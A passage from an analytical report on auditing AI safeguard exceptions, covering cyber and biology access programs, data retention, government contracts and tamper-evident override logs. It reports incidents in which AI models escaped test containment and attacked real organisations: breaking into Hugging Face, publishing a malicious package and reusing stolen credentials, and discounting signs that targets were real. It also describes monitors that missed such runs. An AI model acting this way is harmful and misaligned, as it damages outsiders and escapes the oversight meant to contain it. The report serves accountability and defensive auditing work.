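OpenAI's equivalent program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, which has a separate toggle. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator assigns the grant to a workspace, and the reduced safeguards apply to the work done there. Anthropic therefore gets less of a record than OpenAI of when customers thought they needed an exception, unless OpenAI's customers leave the toggle on.

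Both companies also have programs for biology. OpenAI offers less restricted models to selected life science institutions that have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety, security controls and planned use. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the first participants have enrolled and can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay on. This is safer than removing the classifiers entirely, as Anthropic did for some users in 2025, because someone who stole a researcher's account would still face some blocks.

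Biology exceptions are harder to judge than cybersecurity exceptions. A penetration tester can show written permission from the system's owner, who is also most likely to suffer if the test goes wrong. A virologist can't get permission from everyone a dangerous virus might infect, so reviewers must rely more on the institution's reputation and laboratory controls, which are weaker evidence of what a particular request is for.

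### Fewer blocks, fewer exceptions

Some people who need an exception today won't need one after the developer improves its classifier. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, including harmless ones from students and patients, and sent those questions to a less capable model. Anthropic defended this as a way to release the model for other work while it refined the classifier. Waiting for the refined classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

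At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats that figure. The overall rate does not show how much fallbacks affected biologists, who could have been blocked in nearly every session.

In August, Anthropic's new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests a day, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were professional research that Anthropic meant to block. An 85% cut would leave 150 flags. If those included all 100 research requests, the share of flags that Anthropic intended would rise from 10% to 67%. A log of overrides would then be much more useful, because most entries would be for work that needed permission. Fable 5 still falls back for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists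 need the access program as much as before.

These numbers are invented, and it isn't fully clear what the 85% measures. In August Anthropic described it as a reduction in biology-related fallbacks. With Fable 5.1, it said the improved safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure covers all flagged biology requests, and the second covers only harmless ones. The two could be close if nearly all the flags were false positives, but Anthropic has not published the underlying counts.

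The cybersecurity figure has a similar problem because it mixes better accuracy with a looser rule. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before" and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the change comes from letting everyone search for software vulnerabilities. Under the old rules, Anthropic meant to block searches for flaws that other models couldn't find, so blocks on those searches were not false positives. Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to the Opus models.

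For most users the looser rule is probably an improvement, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But it also reduces what an auditor can see, because there is no grant to examine when the search is open to everyone. When an approved customer looks for a difficult vulnerability under a grant, there should be a record of who the customer is and why they have access.

### Customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep

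A classifier may not recognize an attack that is spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, hoping that one version gets through. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. Automated systems look for misuse, and a small group of approved staff can read conversations through a controlled process, for example when the systems flag a conversation. Each time staff read a conversation, the system records the access in a log that they can't change.

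This monitoring matters more when a customer has a grant, because the classifiers no longer block some of the riskiest work. For that reason, the Cyber Verification Program normally requires data retention.

Many businesses found the policy hard to accept. Banks and law firms, for example, often have strict duties about who may see their clients' information. At the start of September, Anthropic began "backing away" from the requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*) by letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention until a new system was ready. The verification program then adopted the same exemption for customers' internal security work, for every model in the program.

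For such a customer, the grant lifts some of the blocks, and the waiver removes stored data, without which misuse spread over several weeks would be difficult to find. Classifiers still check requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. But with Red Team Access, those classifiers should let exploit writing through.

The two exceptions also have largely unrelated grounds. An organization gets the retention exemption because of its privacy or regulatory duties, which don't show that its employees can safely use a hacking model without outside monitoring. The rules don't describe any extra review for organizations that want both exceptions.

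The verification program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support it. For now, the program is therefore open on Bedrock only to organizations with a retention exemption. Oddly, this means that organizations without an exemption have to wait even if they would accept monitoring.

Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the logs in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems will still look for patterns of misuse but send their warnings directly to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to review them. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

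This is better than storing nothing, and a bank's own security team may understand a suspicious session better than Anthropic would. It should also help when an outsider steals an employee's password, because the bank and Anthropic both want to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer is at fault. The financial technology company FIS, for example, has tested models through Project Glasswing and plans to route warnings to its own security team. Nothing suggests that FIS has misused its access. But if a security team with the fewest restrictions used a model in ways it wasn't approved for, the first warning might go to that same team.

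Even the standard 30-day retention period is short for an audit. An auditor who came once a year could read only about a month of ordinary conversations, roughly 8% of the year's total. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations longer, but a sample drawn only from those would exclude any misuse the automated systems missed. The auditor would need to visit every month, or Anthropic would have to set aside a random sample of overrides before deleting the rest.

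### Government customers and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic also makes exceptions to its usage policy, the rules customers agree to follow even when the classifiers don't block a request. In 2024 it announced that contracts with selected government agencies could permit some uses that the general policy restricts, such as lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. Other restrictions remained, including those on weapons design and disinformation campaigns. That November, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies for classified work, according to R&D World.

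In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how far such permission should go. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

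The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already set limits, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. It also denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose. The argument about accountability is strong, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Commanders also can't easily plan around a supplier that might object mid-operation.

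Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of someone's life. The history of Section 702 searches lends this argument some support, because FBI employees used a lawful power millions of times a year before anyone published a count. Anthropic's position also has a practical weakness, because a company may have little ability to check how an agency uses its model on a classified network and could be relying on the agency to report its own violations.

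The choice of rule would also change what an auditor could count. If a contract allows every lawful use, no lawful use needs an exception, so the company's log of exceptions could be empty however the military used the model. A contract with two bans would at least give an inspector a standard to check the agency's records against. An inspector general with the right clearance could do this check without making any operations public.

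### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's rules and announcements for the Cyber Verification Program explain how to get in, but contain few figures on what happens afterward:

| Information | Published? |
|---|---|
| Tiers, evidence required and banned uses | Yes, but without a dated history of changes |
| User limits and target decision times | Yes |
| Grounds for refusal | In general terms |
| Number of Glasswing organizations | Roughly |
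| Number of grants in each tier | No |
| Number of refusals and repeat applications | No |
| Actual decision times | No, only a note that Red Team reviews are running late |
| Withdrawals and misuse found among members | No |
| Number of overrides | No |
| Number of members with zero data retention | No |
| Vulnerabilities found with the models | Yes, for Glasswing partners and Anthropic's own scanning |

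Members have published a little of the missing information. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* announces the security company's acceptance and presents what the company calls the first public map of how the industry is using the program. Such a map can be useful, but companies that advertise their membership are unlikely to be typical.

The published results are almost entirely about benefits. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities found so far are rated critical or high severity, and Claims Journal reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. This is good evidence that defenders are doing valuable work with the models. But without a count of withdrawals or confirmed misuse, readers can't compare that benefit with the harm. Anthropic could publish yearly totals for each tier without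 naming customers or revealing how its classifiers work.

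## Models tested without safeguards and agents run without approval prompts

Customers must apply for reduced safeguards, which leaves a record an auditor can find. No application is required when a developer turns off safeguards to test its own model, or when a programmer lets an AI agent run commands without approval. Both practices are routine, and in 2026 both turned out to matter more than one would expect from the paperwork on them.

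### Why developers test without safeguards

A developer needs to know what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. If the classifiers stay on during a hacking test, a low score may only mean that the classifiers work. Anthropic therefore runs its cybersecurity tests without the classifiers and misuse monitoring it adds before general release. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

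Testing a model without safeguards counts as an exception, even though the safeguards arguably belong to the released product and never applied to the test. They exist to protect outsiders from the model, and during a test only the isolation of the test environment does that. Anthropic calls such testing "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment is therefore a condition of the exception, and a record should show who checked it before the run. In 2026, containment failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

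On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal hacking test. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and run them without its production classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

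Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before, without knowing whose model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. So there were two sets of records, one outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that an OpenAI team saw the models communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated it.

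### Anthropic searches its transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day the company had found three incidents, in six runs, in which a model had gained access to a real organization's systems:

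- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

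The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environments. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company had noticed any of them. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and they hadn't noticed either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might well have stayed undiscovered for much longer.

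Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is hard to interpret because a model can't attack an outsider from a sealed environment, and Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs with an open connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar challenge, also with the cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 21% is probably a better guide to what this model does when the connection is open.

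### What the stored transcripts made possible

Anthropic could find the April incident in July because it had kept the transcripts. It would have deleted them by then if it had applied the 30-day limit that is standard for customers' conversations with its most capable models.

The company could also correct its first search. In August, while assembling transcripts for outside investigators, staff found a set that the July search had missed, in which the model also turned out to have internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

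This is decent evidence that no large group of serious incidents remains undetected, but four known cases are a small test of the scan. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Planting artificial incidents among the transcripts would have given a better estimate of how many the scan misses.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the systems it attacked were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It based this partly on rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the stored transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often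 but usually continued, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

Anthropic admitted that it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Reviewers of hospital records had a similar problem with prescribers' stated reasons for overriding alerts. The person or model using an exception writes the explanation, so an auditor needs other evidence to check it.

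Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main incidents, one type that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the new live monitors reliably caught the behavior.

### What live review would have changed

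The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to stop them. A review the next morning would have been too late for the malicious package, which 15 systems had run within the hour. Slower review would still have been useful, because all four incidents happened in tests from the same contractor, and finding the January one within a few weeks could have led Anthropic to close the connection before April.

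Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts, and it doesn't give the sample size. If the sample was a random 10% of runs, the chance of including at least one of the seven bad runs was about 52%, and at 1% it was about 7%. The reviewer would also have had to recognize the problem.

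Casar asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reading them. This is a good question because the logs don't depend on the model's account of events or on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. One unexpected outside connection would have justified further investigation.

Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor the runs live. It is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. That last measure implies that an employee could lift a safeguard by accident, in which case there would be no granted exception to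 record.

### The independent investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

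Two other METR reports on Anthropic from that autumn are easy to confuse with this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. If the same happens with the incident report, readers may learn METR's verdict without being able to check it. For now, they can at least read the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published.

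The OpenAI case moved faster. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in August after a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active. Investigators could find that out in minutes from a proper record of the exception.

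A developer's view of its own models has been incomplete in monitoring as well as in tests. Outside testers working with METR (2026) found weaknesses in a developer's internal monitoring that year.

### Turning off the approval prompt

In a coding agent such as Claude Code, the safeguard is the approval prompt, which the user can turn off. An override occurs when the user has turned it off and the agent runs a command that would otherwise have needed approval. Approving a prompt is not an override, because the safeguard has worked as intended.

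Users often run agents without approval prompts. In data Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows certain commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This looks like drift, since nobody at Anthropic or the users' employers had to decide that half of all users should have one.

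The familiar figure that users approve 97% of prompts covers only the prompts that appear, so it excludes anything agents do without one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a lower figure, 93%, earlier in the year. Neither figure alone is strong evidence of how carefully users review prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who judges every prompt correctly will approve 99.9% of them.

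### Complacency or earned trust?

Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The study suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be adjusting a default they never liked (reposted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

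The best evidence for earned trust is that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study. This would fit people who have stopped checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they do read some of what it shows them.

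But interruptions may rise partly because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer stop the agent by saying no to one, so they have to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

The evidence for complacency comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with alert fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because they were just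 as low at the start.

Both readings could be right, since a user may have good reason to trust an agent with routine work and still miss the one command in a thousand that deletes a database. More data could show which matters more:

| Data needed | If users are complacent | If trust is earned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangerous commands caught, by experience | Falls | Stays level or rises |
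| Time spent on a prompt before approving | Short for every command | Longer for risky commands |
| Projects where users turn prompts off | All kinds, including live systems | Mostly work that is easy to undo |
| Timing of interruptions | Mostly after the damage | Mostly before it |
| Serious harm per 1,000 sessions, following the same users | Rises after they turn prompts off | Stays about the same |

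Anthropic probably has much of this already, apart from the results for planted commands, which would require a new experiment with real users' consent.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

On August 14, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so having both check every command would have blocked 943.

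That is a strong argument for the change, at least for users who were approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker support because it covers only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have the higher rate of harm per session. Anthropic would need to publish how often it flags sessions in each mode for readers to compare those rates.

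The classifier also makes mistakes about permission. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, it let 17% through. The cases weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the Wilson interval would run from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as consent to overwrite the project's history. Vague permission makes it hard for any reviewer to judge what the user authorized.

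The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, to keep those explanations from swaying its decisions. Auditors reviewing a log could similarly judge each action before reading the stated reason for it.

The new default will also lower the number of human approvals, because many commands that used to trigger a prompt now go to the classifier. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2027 will need separate totals for commands that a person approved, commands that the classifier allowed, and commands that ran with no check.

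Exceptions that are part of routine work are seldom recorded as exceptions. A test configuration that turns off the classifiers and a settings file that lets an agent run any Python command without approval both remove a safeguard, but the people who write them see them as ordinary setup. A company's list of exceptions will probably include neither, so an auditor should also ask for the test configurations and settings files.

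## What a log of safeguard overrides would record and how to keep it complete

Sometimes the setting that turns off a safeguard also turns off the logging that would record it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms the company uses to collect feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic still had the conversations and later used a model to scan them. Staff read 62 that the scan had flagged and found no misuse that gave an attacker real help.

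The gap would not have appeared in a list of grants, because nobody had granted anything, or in a list of overrides, which would have been empty. A useful log therefore needs a way to detect missing entries as well as the right fields.

### The grant entry and the override entry

One grant can cover thousands of overrides, so it makes sense to record the reviewer's decision once and give it a number. Each override entry then needs only that number and the details specific to that override.

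*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar log for organizations that build or use language models. The log holds approvals and waivers alongside technical events, such as a new model version going live. Each waiver records who made the decision, the reason, the systems it covers and any limits on time or scope.

Here is a grant entry for Ashdown Testing, an invented penetration-testing firm:

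| Field | Example | Helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grant number | G-0418 | Both |
| Applicant | Ashdown Testing, with its business registration number | Both |
| Application and decision dates | January 11 and January 22, 2027 | How well |
| Earlier applications | One, refused on January 4 because the certificate named another company | How often |
| Grounds | Penetration tests for clients | How well |
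| Evidence checked | Testing accreditation, found in the accreditor's public register on January 20 | How well |
| Approver | Reviewer 31, confirmed by reviewer 12 | How well |
| Safeguard lifted | Cyber classifier, for penetration testing and exploit writing only | Both |
| Scope | One workspace, nine named testers, two named model versions | How well |
| Conditions | Written permission from the client before each test; Ashdown keeps conversations for 12 months | How well |
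| End date | July 22, 2027 | Both |

And here is one override under that grant:

| Field | Example | Helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 7730412 | How often |
| Time of the request and of the entry | March 2, 2027, 14:07:31 and 14:07:32 | Both |
| Grant number | G-0418 | Both |
| User | Tester 5 | How well |
| Job | Job 17, which the client authorized for March 1 to 12 | How well |
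| Model version | The exact version that answered | Both |
| Safeguard that would have fired | Cyber classifier, version 8 | How often |
| Category | Exploit writing | Both |
| Outcome | Answered in full | Both |
| What the model produced | A working exploit for a known flaw in a web server | How well |
| Conversation | Ashdown stores it; the log holds a hash, a short code computed from the text | How well |

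Software can fill in nearly all the fields needed to measure how often overrides are used. Most of the fields for judging how well they are used refer to evidence outside the log. A reviewer can confirm from the log alone that the request fell within the job's dates and the grant's categories, but would have to read the client's written permission to find out whether the client owned the web server.

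"Grounds" and "evidence checked" are separate fields so that readers can tell what the applicant claimed from what the reviewer did to verify it. The scope lists two model versions so that the exception doesn't automatically extend to a stronger model.

Ashdown's testers would only choose a job number at the start of a session, instead of typing a reason for each override. This is much less work and gives a reviewer something to check. Boston prescribers' stated reasons often failed to justify their overrides, and some FBI agents apparently stopped running searches they should have run because the paperwork was too much trouble. Security testers who had to type reasons could react in the same way, or switch to a downloadable model that has no log.

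Compliance guides list much the same information. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes their lists, which include the agent's identity, the person who authorized it, the operation and the result of the policy check. The guides also recommend that software create the record when the event happens, instead of reconstructing it when the task ends. If each entry gives both the time of the override and the time it was recorded, late entries are easy to find. An emergency override would have "pending" in place of a grant number until someone decides whether to grant it.

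### Finding the overrides that nobody logged

An ordinary software log contains whatever its programmers chose to write to it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that audit records should instead be "complete by construction". For overrides, this could work as follows:

1. A gateway numbers and counts every request before any safeguard runs.
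2. The serving system, which runs the model, reports the safeguards it actually applied to each request. A classifier counts as applied only if it left a verdict.
3. If the system applied less than the default set, it writes a line to the override log before it sends the answer.
4. Every hour, a program that belongs to a different team compares the request numbers from the gateway, the serving system and the log.

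A request that the system handles under non-default safeguards is an exempt request. Two equations should then hold:

all requests = requests under default safeguards + exempt requests

exempt requests = lines in the override log

Suppose the gateway counts 1,000,000 requests in a day. The serving system records 980,000 with a full set of verdicts and 19,400 marked as exempt. The remaining 600 ran with missing safeguards, and no one marked them as exempt. The log has 19,350 entries, so another 50 exempt requests are missing from it. That makes 650 possible unlogged exceptions to investigate, though some may turn out to be crashes. The program should match individual request numbers as well as totals, because 50 missing entries and 50 duplicates would leave the total unchanged.

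The first equation is essential. In the contractor case, a system that relied on the same flag would have reported zero exempt requests, matching an empty log, so the second equation would have balanced for eleven months. A gateway that counted requests independently of the flag would have shown millions without a biology verdict.

The log also includes exempt requests that no safeguard would have blocked. These are not overrides, so the request number, time and grant number are enough.

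The closest thing to a standard for this kind of counting is a draft for recording refusals. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, requires a system to record each attempt before any safety check begins, and then exactly one outcome:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

An attempt without an outcome is a sign that something is missing from the log. But if someone deletes both the attempt and its outcome, the totals still match, and a request that the system never recorded appears in neither total. Kamimura acknowledges both limits. The draft also has no standard field for a lifted safeguard, so an override would look like any other generation. Its format allows extra fields, though, so a grant number would be easy to add. As of October 2026, there were no known implementations outside Kamimura's own organization.

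Comparing counts inside one company works well for catching accidental errors. To catch a company that wants to hide something, an auditor needs a count from someone else, as when judges and prosecutors report wiretaps separately. Cloud companies could supply that count. Anthropic lets approved customers use their grants through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep their own usage records for billing. If Google billed for 40,000 requests from a project with reduced safeguards and Anthropic's log had 31,000 lines for it, someone would have to explain the difference. The log has to cover these platforms anyway, because customers could otherwise keep their overrides out of it by changing supplier.

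The log also needs the test that would have exposed the FBI's filter tool, with known requests sent through every route into the model.

Step 3 makes customers wait for the log, and a developer may worry about the delay. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies the overhead of saving a durable receipt for each policy decision. It is harder to decide what to do when the log fails, perhaps while a customer is fighting off an attack. The system could return to the default safeguards until the log recovers. The drawback is that customers would then get answers only to ordinary questions, not to those that need an exemption.

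Storage is a weaker objection. At one kilobyte per line, a log of all 133 million contractor exchanges would take up 133 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Storing the full conversations would take far more space, and paying people to read them would cost more than storing them.

### Running the safeguard silently

A developer can tell which exempt requests were overrides only if it keeps running the blocking classifier on them and records the result without acting on it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it gave to vetted partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic, classifiers monitored for prohibited and dual-use requests but did not block any. So this approach is practical, and the extra cost should be small for a developer that already runs classifiers on all its other traffic.

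The silent verdicts supply the part of the override rate that is otherwise missing:

override rate = silent flags on exempt requests / (silent flags on exempt requests + blocks on ordinary requests)

With 300 silent flags and 1,700 ordinary blocks, the rate is 15%.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because a block changes what people do next. An ordinary user who gets blocked may reword the request four times, which adds five blocks to the count. An approved tester gets an answer the first time but may then make another 40 requests that the classifier flags, long after an ordinary user's session would have ended. The two effects push the rate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Counting sessions with at least one flag, alongside individual requests, would reduce the problem.

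When a developer retrains the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology, override counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. For a month after the change, the developer could run the old and new versions on the same sample of traffic to estimate how much of a later drop in overrides is due to the retraining.

A safeguard is harder to run silently when it is trained into the model. If a developer gives a customer a version trained to refuse less, there is no separate decision to record. Staff would have to send the same request to the ordinary model and see whether it refuses. This roughly doubles the computation, so it is best done on a sample of requests. Approval prompts in a coding agent are easier to run silently, because the software can record when it would have shown one.

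### Tests and employees

A log that covered only customers would have left out the contractor traffic and the test runs in which models broke into real companies. Developers treat customers' exemptions more formally. Anthropic lists "access controls for guard exemptions" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also tests for those dangers with "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had their training to avoid harm removed. A log of classifier settings would not show that such a version was in use, so the model version field has to be exact.

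One grant can cover a whole series of tests. It should name the model version, the person who approved the grant, the person who checked the test environment's isolation, and the date access ends. One override entry per run is probably enough, as long as the developer keeps the transcript.

Test runs and research experiments may not pass through the customer gateway, but a company's computing cluster has to schedule every job. An auditor can therefore ask for all jobs that loaded a recent model and compare them with the runs in the log. This check would miss copies of a model on machines outside the cluster.

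The log should cover employees' use of AI agents in the same way. Anthropic reports that it has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, but a complete log would also have to include the rest. If an employee accidentally runs an agent with weaker protections, the system should still write an entry and leave the grant number blank. Reviewers should check those entries first, because nobody approved the exceptions.

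When an agent works on a customer's own machines, the developer sees the requests to the model but may not see which commands ran without approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of logging among three parties. Developers build the logging, the organizations that deploy agents configure and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. A shared job number would let an auditor combine these records. The division is sensible, but it leaves the employer responsible for recording its own staff's exceptions, and many small firms will not do this.

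### Making later changes visible

Even a complete log is of little use if its owner can secretly rewrite it before an audit. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, can make such changes visible. It turns any text into a code of fixed length, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. In practice, nobody can find two texts with the same code.

In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. If H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and e₁ to e₄ are four entries, then:

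- h₁ = H(e₁ ‖ start), where "start" is a fixed word
- h₂ = H(e₂ ‖ h₁)
- h₃ = H(e₃ ‖ h₂)
- h₄ = H(e₄ ‖ h₃)

If someone alters e₂, then h₂, h₃ and h₄ no longer match. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that works this way. Replaying the chain cannot by itself confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although they write that it can. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a similar chain in a screen-sharing tool, notes that the check still passes when the log is empty or its end is missing. Someone with full control could also change e₂ and recalculate h₂, h₃ and h₄.

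The remedy is to give outsiders the latest code. Once a regulator has h₄, the developer can't drop e₄ or rewrite e₂ without producing a code that differs from the regulator's. Entries can still be changed undetected until a code covering them is sent out, so a developer that publishes a code once a year could alter up to a year of entries. Kamimura suggests registering entries daily when the log is voluntary and within minutes when the law requires records.

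To check one entry in a chain, an auditor needs all the later ones too. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the codes in pairs. The formulas below follow Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*:

- L₁ = H(0 ‖ e₁), and in the same way L₂, L₃ and L₄
- P = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)
- Q = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)
- R = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q)

The 0 and 1 keep anyone from passing off a combined code as an entry. The developer publishes only R, the root.

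Suppose an auditor wants to check that e₃ is in the log. The developer gives the auditor e₃, L₄ and P. The auditor calculates L₃ from e₃, then Q from L₃ and L₄, then R from P and Q, and compares the result with the published root. The auditor never sees the other three entries. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 codes.

The tree can also show that a log has only grown. When the log had three entries, its root was H(1 ‖ P ‖ L₃). Given L₃, L₄ and P, the auditor can calculate both the old root and the new one. If both match what the developer published, the first three entries are unchanged. If somebody had edited e₂ after the old root was published, P would be different and no set of codes would fit both roots.

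None of this guarantees that an entry is true. A reviewer at the developer could write "accreditation checked" without opening the register, and the tree would preserve the false statement. The tree also can't reveal an override that nobody entered, so the request counts are still necessary.

### Website certificates and secret court orders

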